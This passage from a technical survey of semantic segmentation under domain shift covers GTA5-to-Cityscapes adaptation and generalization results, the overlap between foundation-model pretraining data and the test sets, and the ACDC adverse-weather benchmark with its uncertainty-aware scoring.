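The source dataset can affect which classes a model segments poorly. With the same MiT-B5 backbone, MIC has an IoU of 56.9 for fences when trained on GTA5 but only 7.8 when trained on SYNTHIA. A model can also score well overall and still do poorly on classes that are important for driving, such as riders. The version of MIC that scores 77.5 overall reaches 98.3 for roads and 94.7 for sky but only 56.6 for riders.

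### Tuning on the test images

The protocol has no separate target validation set, so researchers usually compare settings on the same 500 photographs they use for the final score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject this practice in domain generalization. Here, a method tuned this way is also not fully unsupervised, despite the task's name, because it needs 500 labelled target images to find its settings.

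Ou and colleagues' score depended considerably on the weight they gave one part of their loss. The model scored 70.1 with a weight of 0.005, 72.0 with 0.01, 70.2 with 0.05 and 69.4 with 0.1. Their headline score is the highest of these, 3.7 points above DAFormer. The next weight up or down would have given about half that gain. A developer without labelled target photographs would not know which weight to choose.

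Choosing the best of several results also raises a score even when the settings make no real difference. If ten settings are equally good and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the ten will be about 0.8 points above the average. Khan and colleagues report a gain of 1.05 points over their own run of MIC, which scored 75.55. The gain over MIC's published score of 75.9 is 0.7 points.

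Tuning a few settings cannot explain large improvements, such as the rise from AdaptSegNet's 42.4 to MIC's 64.2 on the same backbone. If all researchers tuned equally hard, the ranking would also remain roughly fair, even though every score would be too high. Zhou and colleagues reduce the concern further by averaging over three runs and using the same settings, which they tested with DACS, for all four methods. But the test photographs are still the same, so differences of about one point between recent methods deserve little trust without repeated runs or new images.

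Researchers could instead choose settings on half of the validation images and report the score on the other half, or use the official test set for the final score. They could also avoid using target labels for tuning by holding back some game frames, although the settings that work best on the game may not work best on real streets.

### How much of the progress comes from backbones

The rise from 42.4 to 79.8 comes from both better adaptation and better backbones. MIC gained 11.7 points when MiT-B5 replaced ResNet-101, and SePiCo, another self-training method, gained 9.3 from the same change. The DINOv2-L network scores 71.8 without any adaptation, more than DAFormer with adaptation. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) had already reached 77.1 by putting a smaller DINOv2 backbone into an existing type of method.

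But comparisons on the same backbone show that adaptation itself has improved too. With ResNet-101, scores rose by 21.8 points between AdaptSegNet and MIC. With MiT-B5, they rose by 9.2 points between DAFormer and the best MiT-B5 result in the table. To be fair, a new method should be compared with others on the same backbone. Fan and colleagues' 54.4 should therefore be compared with the other ResNet-101 results rather than with 79.8. It beats most of the early ResNet-101 methods but remains well below MIC.

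### A narrow target

Cityscapes covers a small part of the world's streets, mostly in German cities and in fair weather. Englert and colleagues call it a relatively narrow target. A network could raise its score by learning what is specific to these streets and the camera that filmed them, without improving anywhere else.

Adapting from GTA5 to Cityscapes raised the score on Cityscapes by 8.0 points, from 71.8 to 79.8. On WildDash2, a varied collection of real driving scenes kept out of training, the score rose by 3.5 points, from 65.5 to 69.0. The network thus learned something about real photographs in general, but more than half of the gain on Cityscapes did not carry over to WildDash2.

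Englert and colleagues found that more unlabelled photographs of the same kind made little difference. Adding the extra Cityscapes images changed the Cityscapes score from 79.8 to 79.5. Adding photographs from four other datasets, including night scenes and bad weather, gave 80.3 on Cityscapes and 70.5 on WildDash2. More varied target data therefore helps slightly on scenes that Cityscapes does not cover. Older methods can face a trade-off. With more varied source and target data, MIC's score fell from 75.9 to 73.7 on Cityscapes but rose from 55.2 to 60.1 on WildDash2, so testing only on Cityscapes would have favoured the version that does worse on WildDash2.

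A narrow target is sometimes appropriate. A company that plans to run buses in one city has good reason to adapt a model to that city, and a loss of generality may be acceptable.

### Labelling a few photographs instead

The strongest practical objection to the benchmark is that people can label a small number of photographs instead of choosing between 2,975 and none. At 90 minutes each, labelling 186 photographs takes 279 hours, or about seven weeks of work for one person. Englert and colleagues compared this option with adaptation, using labelled images from three synthetic datasets: GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn.

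| Cityscapes labels | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| 186 images | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| All 2,975 images | 85.1 | – |

Labelling 186 photographs added 3.3 points, while adaptation with unlabelled images alone added 1.8. Combining the two gave the same score as labelling all 2,975 photographs and saved more than 4,000 hours of labelling.

The table also shows that adaptation adds less when the synthetic data are better. With GTA5 alone, it added 8.0 points. It helped even less with labelled photographs from other real datasets. A network trained on three of these datasets scored 83.0 on Cityscapes without adaptation and 82.7 with it. Englert and colleagues doubt that gains of a few points justify the more complicated training, and they do not regard adaptation as a key technology for driverless cars.

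Their own results provide the best argument for adaptation. When they replaced UrbanSyn with SynScapes, another synthetic dataset, the score fell from 79.7 to 75.9 without adaptation, but only from 81.5 to 80.8 with it. A developer with no labelled photographs from the target cannot tell in advance which synthetic dataset is better, and adaptation makes a poor choice lower the score much less. Adaptation is also more attractive where labelling is slower. Fan and colleagues cite 3.3 hours to label a single street photograph taken in bad weather, more than twice the time for an ordinary one.

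## Training on GTA5 alone and testing on several real datasets

Single-source domain generalization is stricter than domain adaptation because it allows no images from the target domain during training. Researchers train a network on labelled GTA5 frames, fix its weights, and test it on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary Vistas. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) describes this benchmark as a common proxy for how well segmentation methods generalize. The benchmark uses the same 19 classes as the adaptation benchmark, and researchers usually summarize the results by averaging the three mIoU scores.

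### Three sets of real streets

BDD100K has driving scenes from various parts of the United States. Its segmentation part has 7,000 training, 1,000 validation and 2,000 test images. Mapillary Vistas has 25,000 street photographs from around the world, with labels for 66 classes. According to *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020), different photographers took the photographs with phones and other cameras, in varied weather, seasons and times of day. The protocol tests only on validation images: 500 from Cityscapes, 1,000 from BDD100K and 2,000 from Mapillary.

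Testing on several datasets is better than testing on one because a method can happen to suit a particular dataset, as MIC's scores on Cityscapes and WildDash2 showed. Similarly, DRPC (2019) scores 0.8 points higher than RobustNet (2021) on Cityscapes (both are described below), but 3.1 points lower on BDD100K and 6.2 lower on Mapillary.

### Removing style from the features

A network's features contain information about both what is in an image and its style, such as lighting and colours. In *RobustNet*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the style information and keep the rest.

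They started with *instance normalization*, an existing technique that subtracts each channel's mean over the image and divides by the standard deviation. If dim light halves every value in a channel, the normalized values stay the same. AdaIN, the method used to make the stylized images for COCO-C, does the same normalization and then adds a new style.

Instance normalization treats each channel separately, but style also affects how channels vary together. Let $\hat x_{k,p}$ be the normalized value of channel $k$ at position $p$ in an image with $P$ positions. The correlation between channels $j$ and $k$ is

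$$\Sigma_{jk}=\frac1P\sum_p \hat x_{j,p}\,\hat x_{k,p}.$$

*Whitening* pushes all these correlations towards zero. But some carry information about objects, so removing them all can blur boundaries and make classes harder to tell apart.

RobustNet therefore whitens only the channel pairs whose correlations are sensitive to changes in colour and blur. After five rounds of training with normalization alone, Choi and colleagues gave the network each game frame and a copy with altered colours and added blur. If the correlation between two channels is $a$ in the original and $b$ in the copy, the variance of the two values is $(a-b)^2/4$. A change from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a variance of 0.09, while a change from 0.60 to 0.58 gives 0.0001. They averaged these variances over the training images and used the averages to sort the channel pairs into three groups. For the rest of training, they penalized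 the correlations in the two groups with the higher variances.

With a ResNet-50 backbone, ordinary training gave an average mIoU of 27.4 on the three real targets. Instance normalization raised it to 34.6. Adding whitening of every pair of channels did not help (34.4), but selective whitening reached 37.4. The score on held-out GTA5 frames fell slightly, from 73.5 to 72.1. All figures are averages over three runs.

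The method relies on the shift resembling changes in colour and blur. Like image translation, it does not address differences in street layout or class frequency.

### Randomizing style in the training images

Another approach varies the style of the training images rather than changing the features, as Michaelis and colleagues did for object detection. DRPC translates game frames into the styles of real images, for example from ImageNet, and encourages consistent features across the versions of each frame. GTR takes its styles from paintings. WildNet (2022) instead uses ImageNet to add variety to the features.

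Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Probabilistic Modeling Beyond Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, compare these methods with a ResNet-50 backbone. On the three real targets, DRPC averages 34.6, GTR 35.3, WildNet 43.0 and their own method, PDAF, 46.1. PDAF trains on pairs of original and altered game frames to learn a compact description of the change in style. For a new image, a second network estimates this description from the image alone, and PDAF uses it to rescale and shift the features. PDAF tries to correct for each image's style instead of removing style.

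Small differences in scores between papers are unreliable because the baselines differ so much. On Cityscapes, a ResNet-50 network with no special method scored 32.5 in the DRPC paper, 29.0 in the RobustNet paper and 22.2 in the paper on IBN-Net, an instance-normalization method. DRPC's final score of 37.4 is higher than RobustNet's 36.6, but DRPC improved on its baseline by only 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 for RobustNet.

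Style randomization is also much less useful with a stronger backbone. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, added three such methods to two foundation models, first with the backbone frozen and then with the whole network trained. Across the twelve combinations, the largest gain was 0.3 points and the largest loss was 3.0. This is probably because a backbone pretrained on very varied images is already robust to the colour and texture changes that randomization adds.

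### Rein: small corrections to a frozen backbone

Wei and colleagues first froze five foundation models and trained only a segmentation head on GTA5. DINOv2-L averaged 61.1 on the three targets, well above the 47.1 of the best earlier method in their comparison. EVA02 scored 56.2, SAM (a model for outlining objects) 54.2, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, 52.4. Only MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored below the best earlier method, at 43.0, so a large pretrained network is not enough by itself to beat earlier methods.

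Training the whole DINOv2-L network raised the average only to 61.7, and the effect varied by class. On Cityscapes, IoU rose from 47.7 to 81.0 for trains but fell from 55.2 to 44.5 for sidewalks. Wei and colleagues argue that a network with 304 million trainable weights overfits to GTA5 and loses some of what it learned in pretraining.

Their method, Rein, keeps the backbone frozen and inserts small trainable corrections between its layers. Layer $i$ turns the image into a table of features $f_i$, with one row for each of $n$ image patches and $c$ numbers in each row. Rein has its own table $T_i$ of $m=100$ learned rows, called *tokens*, each with $c$ numbers as well. It compares every patch with every token:

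$$S_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f_iT_i^{\top}}{\sqrt c}\right).$$

Each row of $S_i$ contains 100 positive weights that add up to 1. A high weight means that the patch closely matches that token. During training, different tokens can come to match different objects, so patches of road and bicycle can receive different corrections.

Next, Rein combines the tokens according to these weights, but leaves out the first token:

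$$\overline{\Delta f}_i=S_i^{(2:m)}\big(T_i^{(2:m)}W_T+b_T\big).$$

The omission lets the network limit unnecessary changes. If a patch gives a weight of 0.9 to the first token, the other 99 share only 0.1, and they contribute little. A last trainable step produces the correction, which Rein adds to the features before they enter the next frozen layer:

$$\Delta f_i=(\overline{\Delta f}_i+f_i)W_f+b_f,\qquad f_{i+1}=L_{i+1}(f_i+\Delta f_i).$$

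To keep the number of weights small, Rein shares the matrices $W_T$ and $W_f$ across all layers and builds each token table as the product of two thin matrices, $T_i=A_iB_i$, of sizes $m\times r$ and $r\times c$. With $c=1{,}024$ and $r=16$, each layer's table takes 17,984 numbers instead of 102,400. Rein also uses the tokens to form the queries from which the segmentation head predicts object masks. It adds 3.0 million trainable weights in all, about 1% of the size of the backbone. The head has another 20.6 million, which most published counts leave out.

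Rein averaged 64.3, compared with 61.7 for training the whole network. On Cityscapes it kept most of the improvement for trains (70.9) and did better than the frozen model on sidewalks (59.1). Other ways of training a few added weights also beat full training. LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to existing weights, reached 62.7, and a method that adds learned tokens to the input of each layer reached 63.3. Rein's advantage over full training therefore comes only partly from its particular design, and partly from training few weights.

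Rein's margin also depends on tuning. With the EVA02 backbone, it averaged 63.6 at the chosen $r=16$, but 62.1 at $r=8$ and 62.7 at $r=64$, while the rival method AdaptFormer scored 62.6. Wei and colleagues compared these settings on the same three datasets they used for the final scores, although they point out that a developer in this situation has no valid data for such a choice. With DINOv2-L, the setting matters less, and the average stayed between 63.7 and 64.3.

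### Scores from ResNet-50 to the methods of 2026

Later methods mostly keep the frozen backbone and change how the corrections work. FADA (2024) splits the features into coarse and fine patterns and handles each separately. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (SIFR; Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) combines frozen features from DINOv2 and CLIP. It uses a Fourier transform to separate broad variations across the image from fine detail, then learns which frequencies to strengthen or weaken.

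SIFR also revives instance normalization in a new form. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of only the low-frequency part of the features, which lighting and weather should affect most. With Cityscapes as the source, this version scored 0.5 points higher on average than ordinary instance normalization.

The table combines results from Choi, Chen, Wei, Bai and their colleagues with those in *GIFT* (2026), which lists scores for SoMA, another method that trains few weights.

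| Method | Backbone | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special method | ResNet-50 | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 27.4 |
| DRPC (2019) | ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 32.1 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| RobustNet (2021) | ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 37.4 |
| WildNet (2022) | ResNet-50 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 46.1 | 43.0 |
| PDAF (2025) | ResNet-50 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Frozen backbone | DINOv2-L | 63.3 | 56.1 | 63.9 | 61.1 |
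| Whole network trained | DINOv2-L | 63.7 | 57.4 | 64.2 | 61.7 |
| Rein (2023) | DINOv2-L | 66.4 | 60.4 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| FADA (2024) | DINOv2-L | 68.2 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 66.1 |
| SoMA (2025) | DINOv2-L | 71.8 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| SIFR (2026) | DINOv2 and CLIP | 71.3 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 68.6 |

Bai and colleagues present SIFR as the best method on all three targets, but their comparison omits SoMA, which scores half a point higher on Cityscapes. SIFR's average is only 0.3 points higher than SoMA's, a difference small enough that it could come from chance or tuning.

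The average rose by 41.2 points from the first row to the last. Wei and colleagues also trained a whole ResNet-50 network and got 38.9, which is 11.5 points above the first row with the same backbone. The newer segmentation head and training settings therefore account for a substantial part of the increase. Replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv2-L and again training the whole network adds 22.8 points. Rein adds another 2.6, and the later methods add as much as 4.3 more, some of which may come from SIFR's second foundation model.

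The backbone thus accounts for more than half of the progress. Generalization methods helped weaker networks more. With ResNet-50, PDAF scored 18.7 points above ordinary training, while with DINOv2-L, SoMA scored 6.6 points above full training.

### The remaining advantage of target images

Englert and Dubbelman's network has the best adaptation score on Cityscapes, 79.8. This is 8.0 points higher than SoMA's score with the same DINOv2-L backbone, but their network also trained on unlabelled Cityscapes photographs.

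Before adaptation, Englert and Dubbelman's network also scored 71.8 on Cityscapes, as high as SoMA, without any special method for generalization. Wei and colleagues' fully trained DINOv2-L network scored only 63.7. The two networks differ in the parts around the backbone and probably in their training settings. The comparison covers only one target, but it suggests that these differences can matter as much as all the methods developed since Rein. Showing that a new method helps therefore requires comparing it with a strong, well-tuned baseline.

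Better synthetic data also help, as in Englert and colleagues' experiments. When Wei and colleagues added SYNTHIA to GTA5, Rein's score on Cityscapes rose from 66.4 to 68.1. Adding UrbanSyn, which has only 7,539 images, raised it to 78.4. The UrbanSyn images evidently contain something that GTA5 lacks, but Cityscapes scores alone cannot show whether they help as much on BDD100K.

### Whether the target is still unseen

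Wei and colleagues write that Rein reached 78.4 on Cityscapes "without accessing any real urban-scene datasets". This is true of Rein's own training but not of the DINOv2 backbone.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) list the sources of their 142 million pretraining images in an appendix to *DINOv2*. They searched more than a billion web images for ones resembling existing datasets, including the Cityscapes training set. To do this, they converted all the images into features with a pretrained network and grouped the web images into 100,000 clusters. They took 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three Cityscapes photographs, which produced 1.39 million images, and kept one million. They did the same with KITTI, another German driving dataset.

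They also included 1,434,262 images from Mapillary Street-Level Sequences without selection. This is a different dataset from Mapillary Vistas, but both consist of street photographs from the same platform. Together, these three sources contribute 3.4 million images, about 2.4% of the total.

Oquab and colleagues did not train DINOv2 on the Cityscapes photographs. They removed from its training data near-copies of images in the benchmarks they tested on, which include Cityscapes but not BDD100K or Mapillary Vistas. They also left a few datasets out when selecting the pretraining images, to test DINOv2 outside its pretraining domain. Cityscapes was not one of these, so by their standard it lies inside that domain. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) similarly describes the DINOv2 data as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks".

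Later foundation models follow the same approach. *DINOv3* combines a balanced selection of Instagram images with images similar to chosen datasets, and again adds Mapillary Street-Level Sequences. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) lists Cityscapes among the datasets that guided its selection and includes 1.46 million images from the Mapillary sequences.

It is unclear how much this raises the scores. *DINOv3* compares pretraining on unselected images with pretraining on images similar to chosen datasets. Using the similar images raised accuracy by 3.9 points on ImageNet and by 19.4 on a test of finding photographs of Paris landmarks, but by only 0.4 on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects. None of the comparison's five tests involves street segmentation.

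Oquab and colleagues did not use BDD100K to select images, so if the selection mainly helped on Cityscapes and Mapillary, DINOv2 should do relatively poorly on BDD100K. Frozen DINOv2 does score 7.5 points lower there than its average on the other two targets, but the gap is 7.9 points for MAE, which was pretrained on ImageNet alone, and 10.6 for SAM, so BDD100K may simply be harder. EVA02, which has a different pretraining recipe, averages 63.6 with Rein, only 0.7 below DINOv2. Selecting Cityscapes-like images is therefore unlikely to explain most of the advantage of foundation models, although any large web collection probably contains many ordinary street photographs.

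Pretrained models can recognize much of a street without any GTA5 labels. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tests ProxyCLIP, which combines two pretrained models without further training and labels image regions by matching them with class names. It scores 38.2 on BDD100K and 40.0 on Mapillary, compared with 35.2 and 40.3 for RobustNet, which was trained on thousands of fully labelled GTA5 frames.

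The overlap weakens the claim that these methods generalize to a kind of image absent from their training. A high score shows that a backbone pretrained on real street images can learn the 19 classes from game labels and apply them to photographs. As with web-trained detectors on COCO-O, the test falls between domain generalization and unsupervised adaptation.

The practice has good arguments in its favour. Oquab and colleagues used no labels, so the network still had to learn from the game which pixels count as sidewalk or fence. Developers of real systems can use the same pretrained backbones, and they have no reason to avoid photographs of streets. Older methods also relied on real images, since their ResNet backbones were trained on ImageNet and some methods took styles from it too. The scores are relevant without adjustment for a company choosing a model for an ordinary city, but they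 are much weaker evidence about places or cameras that are rare on the web.

Comparisons between methods with the same backbone remain fair because the methods share the same pretraining. Pretraining on real labels is a more serious problem. *SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improves a frozen segmentation model by adding learned patterns to the borders of its input images. That model had already been trained on ADE20K, a dataset of real scenes with a label for every pixel, so the paper's results do not show what a network can learn about segmentation from synthetic labels alone.

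### Targets that are not ordinary photographs of streets

Choi and colleagues also tested their GTA5-trained networks on SYNTHIA, whose computer-generated streets look different from both the game and real photographs. RobustNet improved on ordinary training by only 2.1 points there, compared with 7.6 to 12.2 on the real datasets. With two smaller backbones, it beat IBN-Net on all three real datasets but lost to it on SYNTHIA, by 1.3 and 0.6 points.

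Chen and colleagues' larger comparison is more reassuring. Eight ResNet-50 methods, from DRPC to PDAF, rank in the same order on SYNTHIA as they do by their average on real streets, except that two neighbouring methods swap places. But the best and worst of the eight are only 4.9 points apart on SYNTHIA, compared with 11.6 on real streets.

The clearest warning about foundation models comes from tests on artificially corrupted images. Wei and colleagues trained Rein on Cityscapes instead of GTA5 and tested it on Cityscapes images corrupted at the highest severity. Rein averaged 60.0 over 16 corruptions, almost the same as the 59.4 of HGFormer, an earlier transformer-based method, but the two methods' results on individual corruptions differed widely.

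| Corruption | HGFormer | Rein |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 27.2 | 6.2 |
| Shot noise | 32.9 | 13.1 |
| Impulse noise | 35.7 | 23.0 |
| JPEG compression | 53.6 | 68.8 |
| Snow | 55.4 | 63.8 |

Rein beat HGFormer by an average of 1.9 points on BDD100K and Mapillary, but under heavy noise it nearly stopped working, while HGFormer kept some of its ability. The two methods have different backbones, so Rein's corrections may not be the cause of the failure. A developer whose camera produces grainy images at night could not have predicted this failure from the scores on ordinary streets.

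## ACDC: street segmentation in real fog, night, rain and snow

Cityscapes, the usual test for street segmentation, consists of daytime photographs in fair weather. ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), tests models in harder conditions, using 4,006 photographs of Swiss roads in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Its labels assign nearly every pixel to one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so researchers can test a Cityscapes model on ACDC without changing it.

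### Why simulated weather was not enough

Before ACDC, most labelled datasets of real streets in bad weather had between 40 and about 330 images. BDD100K was larger, but Sakaridis and colleagues looked through its 10,000 labelled images and found only 1,346 in any of the four conditions, including 23 in fog. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reports severe labelling errors in about 70% of BDD100K's 345 night images. Labellers had often marked dark sky as building.

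Simulated weather can be added to clear photographs without relabelling them. But a model trained on the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6 mIoU in ACDC's real fog, slightly below the 46.4 of RefineNet trained on ordinary Cityscapes. A method that combined simulated fog with real foggy photographs reached 51.2.

Simulated darkness worked better. In the 2020 paper, Sakaridis and colleagues used an image-translation network to turn Cityscapes photographs into night scenes. Training on these raised RefineNet's score on real night images from 28.5 to 40.2. The translation network had learned from real night photographs, which may explain the difference. Its images still contained unrealistic artefacts, so testing a model on them could not show whether it handles real night scenes.

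### Driving the same route twice

Sakaridis and colleagues filmed with a GoPro camera while driving in Switzerland for several days, mostly in towns but also on motorways and country roads. Each recording has only one adverse condition, so the foggy drives took place in daytime without rain or snow. The team kept only the parts where the condition was intense.

They then drove each route again in clear daytime weather and used GPS readings to match every bad-weather frame to a clear frame from almost the same spot. On a route with loops, the car passes some places more than once, so the matching also follows the order of the drive to avoid pairing a frame with one from a pass in the opposite direction.

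Each condition has 400 training, 100 validation and 500 test images, except night, which has 106 validation images. The totals are 1,600, 406 and 2,000. No place appears in more than one of the three sets, even in different weather, so a model cannot score higher by memorizing a street. The test labels are not public, so researchers upload their predictions to a server for scoring.

ACDC followed Dark Zurich, the night dataset from the 2020 paper. Dark Zurich's images come from several routes in Zurich, each driven repeatedly on the same day in daylight, twilight and darkness. It has 2,416 unlabelled night images for training but only 201 labelled ones, of which 151 form the test set. ACDC has five times as many labelled night images and adds fog, rain and snow.

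### Pixels that people cannot identify

A night photograph may contain a black area that could be road, sidewalk or grass. Most datasets leave such pixels out of the score. ACDC's labellers work in two stages. They first see only the bad-weather image and leave every doubtful pixel blank. They then also see the clear image of the same place and the original video, and can fill in blanks or correct mistakes. Pixels that remain unclear stay blank and do not count toward the score.

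A second map, the *invalid mask*, marks every pixel whose label changed between the stages, meaning that a person could not reliably identify it from the image alone. These pixels make up about 8% of the labelled pixels in ACDC and about 25% in Dark Zurich. The clear image helps identify buildings and sidewalks but cannot show a pedestrian who was there only at night, which is one reason the video is useful.

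The standard mIoU on ACDC includes the unidentifiable pixels. A model can label some of them correctly from context, since the dark strip beside a road is often sidewalk, but a perfect score is unrealistic.

### A score for knowing when to be unsure

A driverless car may be safer if its vision system reports that it cannot identify an area than if it guesses. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore proposed *uncertainty-aware IoU* (UIoU), which lets a model answer "invalid". For each class,

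$$\text{UIoU}=\frac{TP+TI}{TP+TI+FP+FN+FI},$$

where TP, FP and FN have the same meaning as in ordinary IoU, except that "invalid" answers do not count as FN. TI (true invalid) is the number of unidentifiable pixels of the class that the model marks as invalid, and FI (false invalid) is the number of identifiable ones that it marks as invalid.

Suppose 100 pixels belong to a sidewalk. A person can identify 80 of them from the photograph, and the other 20 only with the clear image. A model labels 75 of the 80 and 5 of the 20 correctly, and labels no other pixels as sidewalk. Its ordinary IoU is 80/100, or 0.80.

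Suppose the model now labels pixels "invalid" when its confidence is low, and that this covers all 20 unidentifiable pixels but also 4 of the 75 it had classified correctly. TP is then 71, TI is 20, FI is 4 and FN is 5, so UIoU is 91/100, or 0.91. A model that labelled every pixel "invalid" would score only 0.20.

ACDC averages UIoU over many confidence thresholds. If a model's confidence is always full, its score equals its ordinary IoU, so a useful confidence estimate should raise the score. The networks' own estimates did not raise it. DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, scored 70.0 with constant full confidence and 67.8 when the probability of its chosen class was used as confidence. With the true invalid masks as confidence, it would have scored 73.3, with the largest gain at night, from 59.2 to 67.1.

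The probabilities do contain some information. On Dark Zurich, the best single threshold raised four models' scores by 2 to 3 points. The average over thresholds is lower, probably because very high thresholds also discard many correct answers. Confidence estimates that look useless in ACDC's average may therefore still help a developer who can choose a good threshold.

### What a Cityscapes model loses

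HRNet, a strong network in 2021, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes. The table shows its scores on ACDC. Because ACDC has labelled training images, it allows a test-to-test comparison. The last two columns split the total drop in score into the part due to the shift and the part due to harder images.

| Condition | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Loss from the shift | Loss from difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
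| Fog | 38.4 | 74.7 | 36.3 | 5.7 |
| Night | 20.6 | 65.3 | 44.7 | 15.1 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 77.7 | 32.9 | 2.7 |
| Snow | 35.1 | 76.3 | 41.2 | 4.1 |
| All four | 35.3 | 75.0 | 39.7 | 5.4 |

Nearly all of the performance loss comes from the distribution shift. Even at night, when the images are clearly harder, the shift accounts for three quarters of the loss. This split between shift and difficulty is approximate because ACDC has about half as many training images as Cityscapes, which may make its images seem harder than they are.

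Other networks lost less than HRNet. DeepLabv2, an older design, fell from 65.1 on Cityscapes to 38.0 on ACDC. Training on ACDC raised its ACDC score to 55.3, so the loss from the shift is 17.3 points, less than half of HRNet's. RefineNet, also older than HRNet, had the best ACDC score of the five networks trained only on Cityscapes, 43.7. Among the four networks trained on ACDC, HRNet came first and RefineNet third.

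Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet has enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes. To test this, they trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC together. It scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images to the training data did not lower its performance in good weather.

The camera may account for some of the apparent effect of weather. Cityscapes used a different camera from ACDC, and ACDC's camera was outside the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that Switzerland is similar enough to the Cityscapes locations to leave visual conditions as the main difference. The 2021 paper has no scores for Cityscapes models on clear images from the ACDC routes, which would measure the camera's effect separately.

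Indirect evidence suggests that such differences matter. GCMA, an adaptation method that starts from RefineNet, trained on unlabelled day and twilight images from Dark Zurich and on Cityscapes images made to look dark. As expected, it beat RefineNet at night, by 42.9 to 29.0. It also beat RefineNet by 6.0 points in fog and 10.5 in snow, although it had trained on neither. Learning to handle darkness may explain these gains, but so may the fact that Dark Zurich comes from the same camera model and the same country as ACDC.

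### Why night is the worst condition

All five networks trained on Cityscapes scored lowest on night images, and so did all four trained on ACDC. Underexposure, noise and motion blur remove detail, and street lamps and headlights create patterns of light that do not occur in daytime.

Segmentation networks do badly in these conditions partly because they were not trained on them. RefineNet had an IoU of 93.9 for sky in fog but 0.1 at night, because its training images contained no black skies. After training on ACDC, its IoU for night sky rose to 78.0. Brightening the photographs does not replace such training. When Sakaridis and colleagues applied three enhancement methods to the Dark Zurich images, RefineNet's score fell from 28.5 to between 17.9 and 23.0. Translating the images from night to day with a neural network reduced it to 7.2. The processed images may look clearer to a person,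 but they still differ from the daytime photographs used to train RefineNet.

The ranking of conditions depends on the class. The following scores are for DeepLabv3+ models that were each trained and tested on a single condition. For trucks, IoU was 8.3 at night and at least 61.7 in the other conditions, which accounts for about 3 of the 14 points by which mIoU was lower at night than in rain. For people, IoU was 67.4 at night but 53.5 in fog, probably because fog hides distant figures that cover few pixels. Snow was the worst condition for roads and sidewalks because it makes them look alike. The condition with the lowest mIoU is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous for pedestrians.

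Training on night images transfers better to fog, rain and snow than the reverse. DeepLabv3+ trained on night images scored between 49.6 and 58.5 in the other three conditions, while the versions trained on fog, rain or snow scored between 38.0 and 46.0 at night.

### Adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC

In this task, a method trains on labelled Cityscapes images and the 1,600 ACDC training images without their labels. Sakaridis and colleagues used DeepLabv2 to test eight methods developed mainly for adapting from synthetic to real streets. Six scored below the unadapted network's 38.0. AdaptSegNet scored 33.4 and ADVENT 32.7, although both improve on the unadapted network when the source is GTA5.

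All eight methods ran with their default settings, so better tuning might have helped. The failures still show that a method's rank on GTA5-to-Cityscapes is a poor guide to how well it works in bad weather. FDA did best, with 45.7. It gives source images the low-frequency colours and lighting of target images, which suits fog and darkness well. It also averaged the predictions of three networks, which gave it an advantage. But the same network trained on 100 labelled ACDC images reached 47.1.

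Separate training for each condition gave the results below.

| Training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes only | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| FDA, with unlabelled ACDC images | 39.5 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| ACDC labels for that condition | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 |

In rain, FDA closed two thirds of the gap between the unadapted network and one trained with labels, but in fog it closed only a third. It was the only one of the seven methods in this test that improved on the unadapted network in snow.

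The paired clear images help more. MGCDA, the successor to GCMA, adapts first to twilight and then to night. After the first step, it creates pseudo-labels for the twilight images and corrects them with predictions for daytime images of the same places. It gives the daytime prediction less weight where the two disagree about something that moves, such as a car that may have driven away. On Dark Zurich, adapting directly to night raised the score from 28.5 to 33.6. Adding twilight images in mixed order gave 34.0, using them as an intermediate step gave 38.2, and adding the daytime corrections gave 42.5. On all of ACDC, MGCDA reached 48.7. RefineNet scored 43.7 without adaptation and 65.3 when trained with ACDC labels.

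In 2026, Fan and colleagues reported 49.5 on Cityscapes-to-ACDC. Current methods can probably do better, because on GTA5-to-Cityscapes their method scored about ten points below MIC with the same backbone. They report results by class and not by weather condition, so it is unclear whether accuracy has improved as much at night as in rain. The 2021 results remain more informative about the separate conditions.

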